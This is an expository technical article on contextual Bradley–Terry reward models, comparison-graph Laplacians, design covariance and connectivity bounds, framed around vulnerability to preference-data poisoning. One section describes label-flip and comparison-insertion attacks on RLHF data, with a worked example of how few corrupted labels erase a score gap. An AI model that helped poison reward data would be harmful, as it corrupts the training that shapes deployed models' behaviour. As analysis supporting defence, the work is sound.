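# From comparison graphs to feature geometry: poisoning vulnerability in contextual Bradley–Terry models

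## Bradley–Terry scores, comparison graphs and reward models

The Bradley–Terry model is a statistical model that uses the results of pairwise comparisons to give each competitor a numerical score. The difference between two competitors' scores determines the odds of either one winning a match between them. Zermelo introduced the idea in 1929, and Bradley and Terry developed the form named after them in 1952. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys its uses since then, from tennis and chess to fights among wild vervet monkeys.

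A newer use of the Bradley–Terry model is in training language models. People read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. A developer fits Bradley–Terry scores to many thousands of these marks and then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Someone who can alter a few marks, or add new ones, changes the scores used in this training. How much a given number of corrupted marks can change the scores depends on the honest comparisons around them. For the classical model, in which each item has its own score, the theory describes that dependence through a graph of which items were compared. For reward models, this graph is broken into tiny pieces, so the theory needs another way to describe the dependence.

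### The model and its fit

Write u_i for the score of item i. The model's central assumption is

P(i beats j) = σ(u_i − u_j), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any real number into a probability. Equal scores give each side a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises the stronger side's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%.

To fit the scores, suppose that i and j met m_ij times and that i won Y_ij of those meetings. If the outcomes are independent, the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole record) is, in the notation of Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*,

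ℓ(u) = Σ [ Y_ij log σ(u_i − u_j) + (m_ij − Y_ij) log σ(u_j − u_i) ],

with the sum running over all pairs. The maximum-likelihood fit picks the scores that make ℓ as large as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to u_i to zero gives a condition with a plain meaning: the fitted scores must predict for each item exactly as many wins as it had.

The likelihood ℓ depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes neither the win probabilities nor ℓ. The data therefore determine the scores only up to a common constant, which statisticians conventionally fix by making the scores sum to zero. Even then, a finite maximum-likelihood estimate may not exist. If one item won all its matches, for example, the likelihood keeps rising as its score goes to infinity. Ford proved in 1957 that a finite and unique estimate exists exactly when, for every split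 of the items into two nonempty groups, some member of each group has beaten some member of the other. A small penalty on large scores avoids this problem but pulls the scores towards one another.

### The comparison graph and its Laplacian

Draw a dot for each item and a line for each comparison, and the result is the comparison graph. Take four items A, B, C and D, with one comparison each between A and B, A and C, B and C, and C and D. The matrix B (not to be confused with the item) has one row per comparison, with +1 and −1 in the columns of the two items. The row for C against D, for instance, is (0, 0, 1, −1). The graph Laplacian is L = BᵀB:

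| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The diagonal counts each item's comparisons, and each entry off the diagonal is minus the number of times that pair met. What makes the matrix useful is the quantity uᵀLu, which for any set of scores u works out as

(u_A − u_B)² + (u_A − u_C)² + (u_B − u_C)² + (u_C − u_D)².

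It measures how strongly a change in the scores would affect the comparisons. Adding the same constant to all four scores gives zero. No other change does, because the graph is connected, meaning that any item can be reached from any other along its lines. If the comparison between C and D is deleted, the last term disappears, and D's score can take any value without changing the predicted outcome of any remaining comparison. Fang and colleagues state the general rule that if the graph is connected and the scores must sum to zero, the win probabilities on its lines determine every score.

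### Scores computed from features

An analyst can rate a newcomer that has no matches from its known properties, such as a team's budget or a recipe's ingredients. *Response Surface Fitting Using a Generalization of the Bradley‐Terry Paired Comparison Model* (Springall, 1973) does this for subjective judgements, using a food test as the example. It scores each item as a weighted sum of measured properties, so fitting the model becomes an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two items' properties.

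*Bradley-Terry Models in R*, an article on a statistical software package, gives a small example of scoring items by their features. The data are citations among four journals, and the only feature is the country of origin, Britain or the United States. The fitted coefficient for American origin is −1.273, so any British journal has a 0.78 probability of beating any American one under the model. Two British journals come out exactly even because they have the same feature value. The model fits poorly, with a residual deviance (a measure of misfit) of 1139 on 5 degrees of freedom, where a good fit would leave a value near 5. Features let a comparison between two items inform the scores of others, but they also force items with the same features to have the same score.

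For language models the thing to score is a response y to a prompt q. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define the model with a score function r of both:

P(y beats y′ given q) = σ( r(q, y) − r(q, y′) ).

This is the contextual Bradley–Terry model. In its linear form, r(q, y) = θᵀφ(q, y), where the feature vector φ(q, y) is a list of numbers describing the pair and θ holds the weights to learn. The win probability is then σ(θᵀx), where x = φ(q, y) − φ(q, y′) is the difference vector of the comparison. Today's reward models replace the weighted sum with a neural network. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual construction as a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with a final layer that outputs one number, usually at the last token of the response. Training still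 minimises the Bradley–Terry negative log-likelihood.

The word "contextual" has a second use in this literature. *Fisher Random Walk* (2025), which concerns the evaluation of language models, has a fixed list of n items, each with its own score function. Only the values of the scores vary with the context, so a comparison graph over the n items can still be defined. A reward model has no fixed list of items. Fang and colleagues class it as a Bradley–Terry model with covariates in which every item's own merit is zero, since a generated response is not a lasting item that could have its own merit.

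### Why one score per response does not work

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) compares two uses of the Bradley–Terry model. In a chatbot arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous language models, the items are the language models. The arena cited in the paper had 130 of them and more than 1.7 million comparisons. In reward data, the items are responses, and N responses typically come with N/2 comparisons, each response appearing in one comparison. Estimating N separate scores from randomly chosen pairs takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

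| Data | Items | Comparisons | Comparisons per item | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot arena | 130 models | 1.7 million | about 26,000 | Sun and colleagues |
| Chatbot Arena, public release | 53 models | 136,000 | about 5,100 | Fang and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness judgements) | 320,000 responses | 160,000 | 1 | Fang and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback | 256,000 responses | 64,000 rankings of four | 1 ranking | Fang and colleagues |

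For HH-RLHF, N log N is about 4 million, ignoring constants, or some 25 times the number of comparisons in the data set. The structure of the comparison graph is a bigger problem than this shortage. The graph consists of 160,000 disconnected edges, each joining two responses. Its Laplacian has 160,000 independent null directions, one for each pair, because the two scores in a pair can shift together without changing the likelihood. Each pair also has only one result, so Ford's condition fails and the winner's estimated lead grows without bound. Fitting a separate score to each response would therefore make each winner infinitely better than its own loser and leave all other comparisons undetermined. It would also give no score to responses outside the data, which a reward model needs to score.

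Collecting more comparisons per prompt does not connect the graphs of different prompts. UltraFeedback ranks four responses to each prompt, which gives 64,000 small, well-connected clusters with no edges between them. Fang and colleagues also conclude that conditioning on prompts splits the graph into disjoint subgraphs, and that any generalisation must come from shared features.

Having people compare answers to different prompts could join the disconnected pieces of the comparison graph. Sun and colleagues note that the mathematics allows this, and they prove that under certain conditions it also improves the labels, because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality and annotators make fewer mistakes when the gap is wide. The proof assumes that an annotator's accuracy depends only on the size of that gap. It therefore takes for granted that, for the same gap, people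 can compare a poem with a sorting routine as reliably as they compare two poems. Most comparisons are still made within a single prompt.

### Prompt-only offsets

Because comparisons are made within prompts, adding any function c(q) of the prompt alone to the reward r(q, y) leaves every predicted probability unchanged. Both responses gain the same amount, which cancels in the difference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, states this as a formal proposition. The single free constant of the classical model therefore becomes one free constant per prompt. In the linear model, a feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its length or language, takes the same value for both responses. Its entry in every difference vector is zero, so the comparisons provide no information about its weight.

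*ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strongly annotators prefer one answer to another, gives the example of a data set that compares poems only with poems and code only with code. Such data provide no evidence that a given poem should score higher than a given program. A trained network will still assign each a score, but their order depends on the network's initial weights and how it generalises.

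This freedom is mostly harmless when training a language model. The offset c(q) adds the same amount to the reward of every reply to q, so it cannot make one reply score higher than another. An attacker who wants to change how the model answers therefore has to change score differences within a prompt. The offset does matter when someone compares scores across prompts, for instance by keeping every answer above a fixed threshold.

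Missing comparisons leave a similar gap. Pukdee and colleagues show that, given enough data, the Bradley–Terry fit brings the model's probabilities as close as it can to the true preference probabilities on average, weighting each pair by how often it appears. This holds even when people's preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. A pair that never appears has zero weight, so errors on it do not affect the fit, and its score difference depends on what the features carry over from other pairs.

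### Two ways to corrupt the data

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, distinguish two attacks. In a label flip, the attacker reverses the recorded winner of an existing comparison without changing the prompt or either response. In comparison insertion, which they call data injection, the attacker adds new comparisons to the data set. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, formalise insertion as adding as few comparisons as possible to an existing set so that training ends near a policy the attacker has chosen. They make the strong assumption that the attacker can find two responses that produce any given difference vector, which may not hold for real text.

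In a made-up version of the four-item graph, C and D meet ten times instead of once, and D wins three. D has no other opponent, so the rule about predicted wins alone determines the gap, and C leads by ln(7/3), about 0.85. If the attacker flips one of C's wins, the lead falls to ln(6/4), about 0.41, and a second flip erases it. Inserting a new win for D has a weaker effect because it leaves all of C's wins in place. One insertion reduces the lead to ln(7/4), about 0.56, and it takes four to bring the two level. The gap between A and C is harder to move because comparisons through B also constrain it.

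Flipping the outcome of a comparison leaves the matrix B and the Laplacian unchanged, because the same items are still compared the same number of times. Inserting a comparison adds a row to B and an edge to the graph, possibly between items that had no connection before.

Under the item-by-item model, a flip in HH-RLHF reverses one isolated pair and changes nothing else, because no edge connects that pair to any other response. That model is unusable, but it does confine the damage. When the model scores responses by their features instead, a flip changes the shared weights θ, and with them the score of every response whose features involve those weights, including responses to prompts the attacker never touched. The honest comparisons also constrain θ, and they resist the change more in some directions than in others. In the classical model, the Laplacian L measures this resistance. It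 is still open which matrix measures it in the feature model. The first candidate is the design covariance FᵀLF, which combines the graph with the matrix F of feature vectors.

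## How features turn the graph Laplacian into a design covariance

The design covariance FᵀLF follows from the definitions in a few lines. Take N prompt–response pairs and m comparisons among them. The matrix F has one row for each pair, holding its d features, and B is the same comparison matrix as before, with responses as its items. Multiplying a row of B by F subtracts the second response's features from the first's, which gives the difference vector x of that comparison. For all rows together,

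X = BF.

In the linear model the scores are u = Fθ, so the score gaps across the comparisons are Bu = BFθ = Xθ. The sum of the squared gaps is

uᵀLu = (Fθ)ᵀBᵀB(Fθ) = θᵀ(FᵀLF)θ = θᵀ(XᵀX)θ,

and because this holds for every θ, XᵀX = FᵀLF. The Laplacian still measures how much a change in the scores would affect the comparisons, but the only changes left to consider are those that some θ can produce.

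The classical model is the case in which each item has its own feature, equal to 1 for that item and 0 for all others. F is then the identity matrix, so X = B and XᵀX = L. Pukdee and colleagues connect the two matrices through the connectivity degree, a quantity in their bound on the error of the fit. It amounts to the spectral gap of L for item scores and to the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix for linear rewards.

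### An example with three prompts

Suppose a data set has three prompts with two responses each, and two features, detail and politeness, describe every response. People compare the two responses to each prompt once.

| Response | Detail | Politeness | Difference vector of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 2 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| 1b | 1 | 1 | |
| 2a | 1 | 3 | (1, 1) |
| 2b | 0 | 2 | |
| 3a | 3 | 1 | (0, 1) |
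| 3b | 3 | 0 | |

The comparison graph has six nodes and three disjoint edges. Its Laplacian has eigenvalues 0, 0, 0, 2, 2 and 2, so the spectral gap is zero. The design covariance adds up one small matrix xxᵀ for each comparison:

XᵀX = [[1,0],[0,0]] + [[1,1],[1,1]] + [[0,0],[0,1]] = [[2,1],[1,2]].

The design covariance has eigenvalues 3 and 1. The eigenvalue 3 belongs to the direction (1, 1), in which the weights on detail and politeness rise together, and all three comparisons provide information about it. The eigenvalue 1 belongs to (1, −1), in which the weight on detail rises as the weight on politeness falls. The second comparison provides no information about this direction because its two responses differ by the same amount in both features.

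The first and third difference vectors add up to the second, just as the gap from item P to item Q is the gap from P to a third item R plus the gap from R to Q. The match is exact if P has score θ₁, R has score 0 and Q has score −θ₂. The three comparisons then become P against R, P against Q, and R against Q, which form a triangle. Although the comparisons share no prompt or response, they constrain one another as the edges of a triangle do, because they depend on the same two weights. In a least-squares fit, each has leverage 2/3 (the share of its fitted value that its own label determines), the same as each edge of a real triangle. With item scores instead of features, the comparisons would be isolated edges, each with leverage 1.

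The eigenvalues do not fully match. A triangle's Laplacian has eigenvalues 0, 3 and 3, while the design covariance has 3 and 1. Unlike leverage, eigenvalues depend on the coordinates used for the scores.

### From a connected graph to a spanning set

Two weight vectors θ and θ′ give the same win probability on every comparison exactly when X(θ − θ′) = 0. The comparisons therefore determine θ exactly when the difference vectors span feature space, or equivalently when XᵀX is invertible. This is the ordinary full-rank condition of regression, and it replaces the condition that the comparison graph is connected.

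The factorisation X = BF also shows which directions the comparisons leave undetermined. A direction θ has no effect on any comparison exactly when its scores Fθ are constant within each connected component of the graph. In reward data, each component consists of the responses to one prompt, so the undetermined directions are those that, for every prompt, give all compared responses the same score. The simplest example is a feature that depends only on the prompt. A feature that varies between responses, but not within the compared pairs, is more troublesome because the trained reward model may later score responses that differ in that feature.

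A connected graph does not imply that the difference vectors span feature space, or vice versa. The three-prompt graph is disconnected, but its difference vectors span the plane. Any two of them would be enough, just as any two edges of a triangle connect its three vertices. A connected graph on four items has at most three linearly independent difference vectors, so if the items have five features, some combinations of weights remain undetermined no matter how many times the items are compared.

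*Ranking with Features* (Saha and Rajkumar, 2018) makes the first of these points with five items and three comparisons: 1 against 2, 1 against 3, and 4 against 5. The graph has two disconnected pieces. But the features of items 3, 4 and 5 are combinations of those of items 1 and 2, and the matrix corresponding to FᵀLF has no zero eigenvalue, so the comparisons still determine all five scores.

### Counting independent items

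Saha and Rajkumar's feature-Bradley–Terry–Luce model (f-BTL) is the linear model for a fixed list of n items, without prompts. They choose α items whose feature vectors are linearly independent and span the features of all the rest. Every other item's score is then a known combination of these α scores, so only α scores must be estimated instead of n. They identify α with the size of the largest set of mutually unrelated items in a "relation graph", which joins items whose features depend on one another. They claim that a good ranking needs on the order of α log α compared pairs, while the classical model needs n log n.

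Their simulations are consistent with this. With items in ten groups, so that α was 10, they raised n from 20 to 500. Their least-squares method needed almost the same number of comparisons throughout, while the three other methods needed more as n grew. Their method also predicted preferences better than the others on two real data sets that do not follow the model, one with 20 cars described by 6 features and one with about 100 kinds of sushi described by 7.

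Features appear to greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed for reward data. Pukdee and colleagues train a linear reward on frozen embeddings from the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which have 4,096 entries. With these features α is at most 4,096, so the required number of comparisons, α log α, is at most about 34,000, ignoring constants. HH-RLHF has 160,000 comparisons, nearly five times that many. With one score per response, it had only about a twenty-fifth of the comparisons it needed.

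The comparison is too favorable to reward data, though, because Saha and Rajkumar's guarantee also requires people to repeat each comparison many times. For 500 items with scores between −1 and 1, their formula requires about 2,600 repeats per pair, and their simulations used 1,000. Their method needs repeats because it takes the logarithm of the observed ratio of wins to losses, which is infinite when one side won every time. Preference data usually have one label per pair. A maximum-likelihood fit can use single labels, but the published guarantee does not cover it.

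Their counting argument also has a gap. They treat the scores as solvable whenever each independent item can be matched to a different compared pair that includes it. Two separate triangles of items, with one feature per item, pass this test because their six items can be matched one-to-one with their six pairs. But no comparison links the two triangles, so the scores in one relative to the other remain unknown. The test is necessary but not sufficient, and the stronger requirement is that FᵀLF be invertible.

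### From Ford's condition to separation

Spanning ensures that at most one set of weights fits best, but whether a best fit exists at finite weights depends on the labels. For item scores, one exists exactly when there is a chain from every item to every other in which each item has beaten the next. This is Ford's condition, which Bong and Rinaldo (2022) also state in terms of chains in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*.

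With features, let z be the winner's feature vector minus the loser's in each comparison. The log-likelihood is −Σ log(1 + e^(−θᵀz)). If some nonzero vector v has vᵀz ≥ 0 for every comparison, then adding a positive multiple of v to θ never lowers the likelihood, so no unique finite maximum exists. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, recount Albert and Anderson's theorem that a finite logistic regression fit exists exactly when there is no such v. For a finite fit, every nonzero weight vector must therefore score at least one recorded loser strictly above its winner.

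This condition is equivalent to Ford's. If Ford's condition fails, the items split into two groups, S and T, such that no item in T has ever beaten an item in S. Scoring every item in S as 1 and every item in T as 0 then puts no loser above its winner. Conversely, if some unequal scores put no loser above its winner, then no item outside the top-scoring group has ever beaten an item in it, so Ford's condition fails for that split.

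Suppose the more detailed or more polite response won each time in the three-prompt example. The winner-minus-loser vectors are (1,0), (1,1) and (0,1), and θ = (1,1) has a positive dot product with each, so the fitted weights grow without bound. Reversing the second label changes the vectors to (1,0), (−1,−1) and (0,1). No direction separates these, and the best fit is θ = (0,0), which predicts a 50% chance for every pair. Two of the eight possible sets of labels give a finite fit. On the corresponding triangle, these are the two in which P, Q and R beat one another in a cycle. If several people judged each pair and each response got at least one vote, separation could not occur and spanning alone would be enough for a unique finite fit.

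Separation is likely when there are many features relative to comparisons. Candès and Sur report Cover's result that, if the labels are coin flips, large samples separate when there are fewer than two observations per feature and overlap when there are more. They extend it to labels that depend on the features, assuming normally distributed features, and show that the threshold is the same without an intercept, which is the case that matches preference data. The better the features predict the label, the more observations a finite fit needs, and that number grows without limit as the prediction approaches certainty. Pukdee and colleagues used 10,000 pairs from each data set, or about 2.4 per embedding entry. Embeddings are not normally distributed, so the theorem gives only a rough guide, but a ratio so near 2 with informative labels suggests that separation is a real possibility. In practice,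 developers stop training early or penalise large weights, which keeps the weights finite but makes their size depend partly on those choices.

For item scores, Bong and Rinaldo bound the probability of separation before any labels are collected. They weight each edge of the comparison graph by p(1 − p), where p is the true win probability, so a match with a near-certain winner counts for little. If the second-smallest eigenvalue of the weighted Laplacian is at least 2 log N, Ford's condition fails with probability at most 2/√N. For 10,000 items, an eigenvalue of at least about 18 limits this probability to 2%. The result holds for any comparison graph and allows lopsided matches. For instance, if all pairs meet equally often, the odds of the best item beating the worst can grow almost as fast as N/log N.

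With features, the natural counterpart of the graph Laplacian is the information matrix H, which weights each xxᵀ by p(1 − p). However, the threshold 2 log N cannot be applied to H unchanged. Multiplying every feature by 10 and dividing every model weight by 10 leaves the win probabilities and the chance of separation the same, but multiplies every eigenvalue of H by 100. A feature version of the theorem would first have to fix the scale of the features.

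### Keeping an item score beside the features

Some models give each item its own score in addition to its features. *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates* (2022) scores item i as αᵢ + xᵢᵀβ, where αᵢ is the item's intrinsic score and xᵢ holds its features. The intrinsic scores can offset any change in β. Dong, Han and colleagues (2024) prove in *Statistical ranking with dynamic covariates* that such a model reaches exactly the same maximum likelihood as the item-by-item model without features. The features help explain the scores but don't improve the fit, and an extra constraint is needed to determine how much of each score they account for.

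Covariates that change from one comparison to the next, such as home advantage or a tennis player's age, do add something beyond the item scores. Dong and colleagues give the exact condition under which the data can determine both the item scores and the covariate effects. The graph must be connected, the covariate differences must be linearly independent across features, and no nonzero combination of covariate differences may equal a set of differences between item scores. Suppose A hosts B, B hosts C and C hosts A. Home advantage adds up to 3 around the triangle, while differences between item scores always add up to 0, so the data can tell the two apart. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) has the same type of rank condition.

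Graph connectivity still matters in the hybrid model because raising the intrinsic score of every item in a connected component by the same amount leaves the score gap in every comparison unchanged, whatever the covariates. The Laplacian is a block of the model's design covariance, which therefore has the Laplacian's zero eigenvalues too. *Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effect* (Luo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the linear covariate effect with a neural network, but its identifiability theorem still assumes a connected graph. Because it keeps the network's weights within fixed bounds, its fit exists exactly when Ford's condition holds for the items.

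A reward model with an extra score for every response would therefore bring back all 160,000 free directions of HH-RLHF. *Covariate Assisted Entity Ranking with Sparse Intrinsic Scores* (2024) instead lets only a few items have intrinsic scores, and it develops a check on whether a model without any such scores fits the data well enough. Such a check is hard to apply to individual responses that each appear only once, because a surprising label could be noise or could reflect a merit that the features miss.

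### What the features assume

Sun and colleagues assume that the true reward is some function of the embedding, so two responses with the same embedding must have the same reward, even if one is correct and the other contains an error that the embedding does not capture. The linear model also assumes that each feature has the same weight everywhere. The triangle in the three-prompt example depends on this second assumption. If people want detail at the first prompt and brevity at the second, the comparison at the second prompt gives no evidence about the value of detail at the first, and the link between the two prompts is an artefact of the model.

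Suppose that people in the example care only about correctness, which is not among the features. At the first prompt the more detailed response happens to be correct, and at the other two the responses are equally good, so the true gaps are 1, 0 and 0. The model can only produce gaps of the form θ₁, θ₁ + θ₂ and θ₂. Even with unlimited labels, the best fit has weights of about 0.63 for detail and −0.32 for politeness. The detail weight is positive because the more detailed response was also the correct one at the first prompt, and the politeness weight is negative because that brings the second gap closer to zero. At a new prompt where two equally good responses differ only in politeness, the model gives the more polite one a 42% chance of winning, when the true chance is 50%.

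The weights also depend on how often each pair appears. If people judge the first pair ten times as often as the other two, the weights become about 0.94 and −0.47, although nobody's preferences have changed. This happens because the fit minimises a frequency-weighted distance to the true probabilities, as Pukdee and colleagues prove. If the features can represent the true preferences, the pair frequencies affect only how fast the estimate converges. Otherwise they also change the weights it converges to, so someone can shift the weights by adding comparisons, even with honest labels.

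More data does not remove such an error. Pukdee and colleagues altered a synthetic set of preferences so that no score function could reproduce it, while keeping the closest Bradley–Terry fit the same. As they raised the number of labels from 128 to about 131,000, the learned scores approached the same target with and without the alteration. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 0.069 to 0.028 on the original preferences, but only from 0.102 to 0.066 on the altered ones. The alteration broke the Bradley–Terry form rather than removing a feature, but the theorem covers both cases.

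The design covariance does not reveal any of this, because it depends on the features and the choice of pairs but not on the labels. In the three-prompt example, it is [[2,1],[1,2]] whether people care about detail, politeness or something that neither feature records.

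## The spectral gap and its replacement

The smallest eigenvalue of the design covariance measures how well the comparisons cover the worst-covered direction of feature space. For item scores, the corresponding quantity is the spectral gap λ₂(L), the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, because the smallest is always zero. For reward data the spectral gap is also zero, even when the data determine the weights of a linear reward, so its replacement must take the features into account.

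### What the spectral gap controls

In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2016) study the minimax error of estimating N item scores from m comparisons, which is the smallest worst-case error any method can achieve. They assume that the graph is connected and that every true score lies between −B and B. In their results for the maximum-likelihood fit û, C is a constant that depends on B but not on N, m or the graph.

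For the pairs that people compared, the error bound doesn't depend on the shape of the comparison graph. The expected squared error of the fitted score gap, averaged over the m comparisons, is at most C·N/m. A long chain, in which each item is compared only with its neighbours, has the same guarantee as a full round robin with the same number of items and comparisons. Given enough data, no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

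For the scores themselves, the graph matters:

expected Σ (û_i − u_i)² ≤ C·N/λ₂(L).

This bound follows from the one on compared pairs. Let e = û − u be the error in the scores. Its entries sum to zero because those of û and u do, so eᵀLe, the total squared error in the score differences over all comparisons, is at least λ₂(L) Σe_i². Dividing the bound on compared pairs by the spectral gap λ₂(L) therefore bounds the total squared error over all items.

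The theorems are useful for understanding how the error grows with N and depends on the graph, but much less useful for estimating its actual size, because the constant C can be very large. For the Bradley–Terry model, C contains the factor 1/(16γ⁴), where γ is the smallest possible value of p(1 − p) when scores lie between −B and B. With B = 1, γ is 0.105 and the factor is about 500. (The paper quotes 0.25 for γ, but that is the value for two evenly matched items.) With B = 2, the factor exceeds 600,000.

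*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015), an earlier version of the same paper, computes the gap for standard graphs with m comparisons spread evenly over the edges. A complete graph has λ₂(L) = 2m/(N − 1) and a total squared error of order N²/m, the best order any graph can achieve. A star, in which every item is compared with one hub, also achieves it. A path has a gap of order m/N³, which with 100 items is about 1/2,000 of the complete graph's gap. A barbell, two complete halves joined by a single edge, also has a gap of order m/N³, even though with 100 items each has at least 49 opponents. In simulations with 40 trials per setting, the complete graph and the star gave the lowest errors and the path and the barbell the highest.

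For the path and the barbell, the upper bound on the error is of order N⁴/m and the lower bound is of order N³/m. The upper bound is probably too high. A barbell has one weak direction, in which one half's scores all rise relative to the other's, but N/λ₂(L) is computed as if every direction were that weak. Shah and colleagues conjecture that the error is proportional to the sum of 1/λ over the nonzero eigenvalues of L, which is of order N³/m for both graphs. In *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*, Lee and Courtade prove sharper lower bounds that confirm one side of the conjecture. For individual pairs, Han and colleagues prove a bound that combines a pair-specific term with a remainder of order (log N)²/λ₂(L).

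The Laplacian has this role only because the model gives each item a score. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (Pananjady, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies models that assume only an underlying order of the items. In the simplest of them, the better item wins with the same probability whatever the distance between the two. If a hub beats two items with that probability, repeating those comparisons never shows which of the two is better. With unlimited data, a score model recovers every win probability on any connected graph, but the order-based models fail to do so on many connected graphs. Their error depends on graph properties that are not directly related to the Laplacian's eigenvalues.

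### The connectivity degree

The connectivity degree of Pukdee and colleagues has the model class in its definition. Write Δf for f(q, y) − f(q, y′), the score gap that a reward function f gives to two responses. For a class of reward functions, a distribution of training comparisons and a test distribution Q of prompts and responses, the connectivity degree λ_conn is the smallest value, over all pairs f and g in the class, of

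(average of (Δf − Δg)² over the training comparisons) / (variance of f − g across responses to a prompt, averaged over test prompts).

The ratio is small if the training comparisons barely distinguish two reward functions that disagree widely on the test responses. Adding an offset that depends only on the prompt does not change the denominator, which measures variance among responses to the same prompt.

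For item scores with a uniform test distribution, the class contains every list of N scores, and the appendix derives the connectivity degree λ_conn = N·λ₂(L)/m. The main text calls this equivalent to the spectral gap, which is true up to the factor N/m. The m appears because the paper weights each edge by its share of the comparisons, and the N because the variance is averaged over N items. Dividing Shah and colleagues' bound for compared pairs by λ_conn gives exactly their per-item bound on the scores.

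For linear rewards, let Σ_P = XᵀX/m be the average of xxᵀ over the training comparisons, and let Σ_Q be the corresponding average over test comparisons. Then

λ_conn = smallest value of θᵀΣ_Pθ / θᵀΣ_Qθ,

which is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_Q^(−1/2) Σ_P Σ_Q^(−1/2). This version allows any distribution of test pairs and equals 1 when training and test comparisons have the same distribution. (For independent pairs of test responses it is half the version with the variance, because the average squared difference of two independent draws is twice their variance.)

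For the linear case, the paper's main text describes the replacement for the spectral gap as the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. This omits Σ_Q, so the value depends on the units of the features. In the example with three prompts, the design covariance is [[2,1],[1,2]], with smallest eigenvalue 1. If politeness is recorded on a scale with a tenth of the range, its fitted weight becomes ten times larger and every win probability stays the same, but the smallest eigenvalue falls to 0.015. Measuring against the test distribution removes this effect because the change of units alters Σ_P and Σ_Q in the same way.

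It also makes the answer depend on what people will use the reward model for. If half the test pairs differ by one point of detail and the other half by one point of politeness, the connectivity degree is 2/3 on either scale. If every test pair instead trades one point of detail for one point of politeness, it falls to 1/6, because the three comparisons cover this trade-off worst. If the more detailed response is always more polite by the same amount, it is 1/2. A direction that the training comparisons leave undetermined does no harm if the test responses never vary along it. If they do vary along it, the connectivity degree is zero.

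Because the definition of λ_conn uses averages, collecting twice as many comparisons of the same kind doubles the raw eigenvalue but leaves λ_conn unchanged. The connectivity degree therefore describes the mix of comparisons and has to be read together with their number. The averages also omit the factor p(1 − p) that appears in the information matrix H, so a comparison with a near-certain winner raises λ_conn as much as a close one, although its label is less informative.

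### When a well-connected graph helps

The spectral gap does still give a guarantee for linear rewards, in one direction. Pukdee and colleagues do not state it, but it takes three steps to derive. First subtract the average feature vector from every row of F, which leaves all difference vectors unchanged. For any weight vector θ of length 1, the scores Fθ now sum to zero, so

θᵀ(FᵀLF)θ = (Fθ)ᵀL(Fθ) ≥ λ₂(L)·|Fθ|².

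The squared length |Fθ|² is at least s², where s is the smallest singular value of F, that is, the least length that Fθ can have. Hence

smallest eigenvalue of FᵀLF ≥ λ₂(L)·s².

A large spectral gap therefore ensures that the comparisons cover every direction, as long as the features vary in every direction. If one feature is a linear combination of the others, s is zero and the guarantee no longer holds.

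The converse fails, as the three-prompt example shows. With only the three comparisons within prompts, the inequality gives a lower bound of zero, but the smallest eigenvalue is 1. If people had compared all 15 pairs of the six responses, the spectral gap would be 6. Since s² is 1.89, the smallest eigenvalue would be 6 × 1.89, or 11.3, and the inequality would be exact. Dividing each eigenvalue by the number of comparisons gives 0.75 for all pairs and 0.33 for the within-prompt comparisons, so comparing all pairs covers the worst direction only a little more than twice as well per comparison.

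A similar argument works prompt by prompt. Let F_c be the feature matrix after subtracting from each response's features the average over responses to the same prompt. If every prompt's comparison graph has a spectral gap of at least ℓ, the smallest eigenvalue of FᵀLF is at least ℓ times the squared smallest singular value of F_c. A single pair has ℓ = 2, and four responses with all six comparisons have ℓ = 4. In the three-prompt example, the squared singular value is 0.5, so the bound is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the smallest eigenvalue. For reward data, then, the missing edges between prompts are harmless in themselves. The comparisons give little information about feature directions in which responses to the same prompt hardly differ, even if the features vary a great deal between prompts.

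### Connectivity and accuracy

Pukdee and colleagues prove that, for m training comparisons and with probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted reward's average squared error in the score gaps of test pairs is at most a constant times

(1/λ_conn) · (1/c_B) · ( R + M_B·√(log(2/δ)/m) ).

Here R is the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how well its functions can match random labels on the training pairs. If rewards lie between −B and B, c_B is the value of p(1 − p) at the largest possible reward gap, 2B, and M_B = log(1 + e^(2B)) is the largest loss on one comparison. The proof first shows that the fitted function's average loss is close to the best in the class. Because the Bradley–Terry loss has curvature of at least c_B, a small excess loss implies a small error in the reward gaps on the training comparisons. Dividing this error by λ_conn converts it into an error on the test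 pairs, as dividing by the spectral gap does for item scores.

Because the theorem covers every class of reward functions, its rate is slower. For a linear class with bounded weights and features, R falls as 1/√m, so the bound on squared error does too, while Shah and colleagues' bound falls as 1/m. The theorem assumes that the true reward belongs to the class. The version without this assumption has an extra term for the misfit on the training comparisons, which is also divided by λ_conn. Low connectivity therefore magnifies errors from missing features as well as errors from noisy labels.

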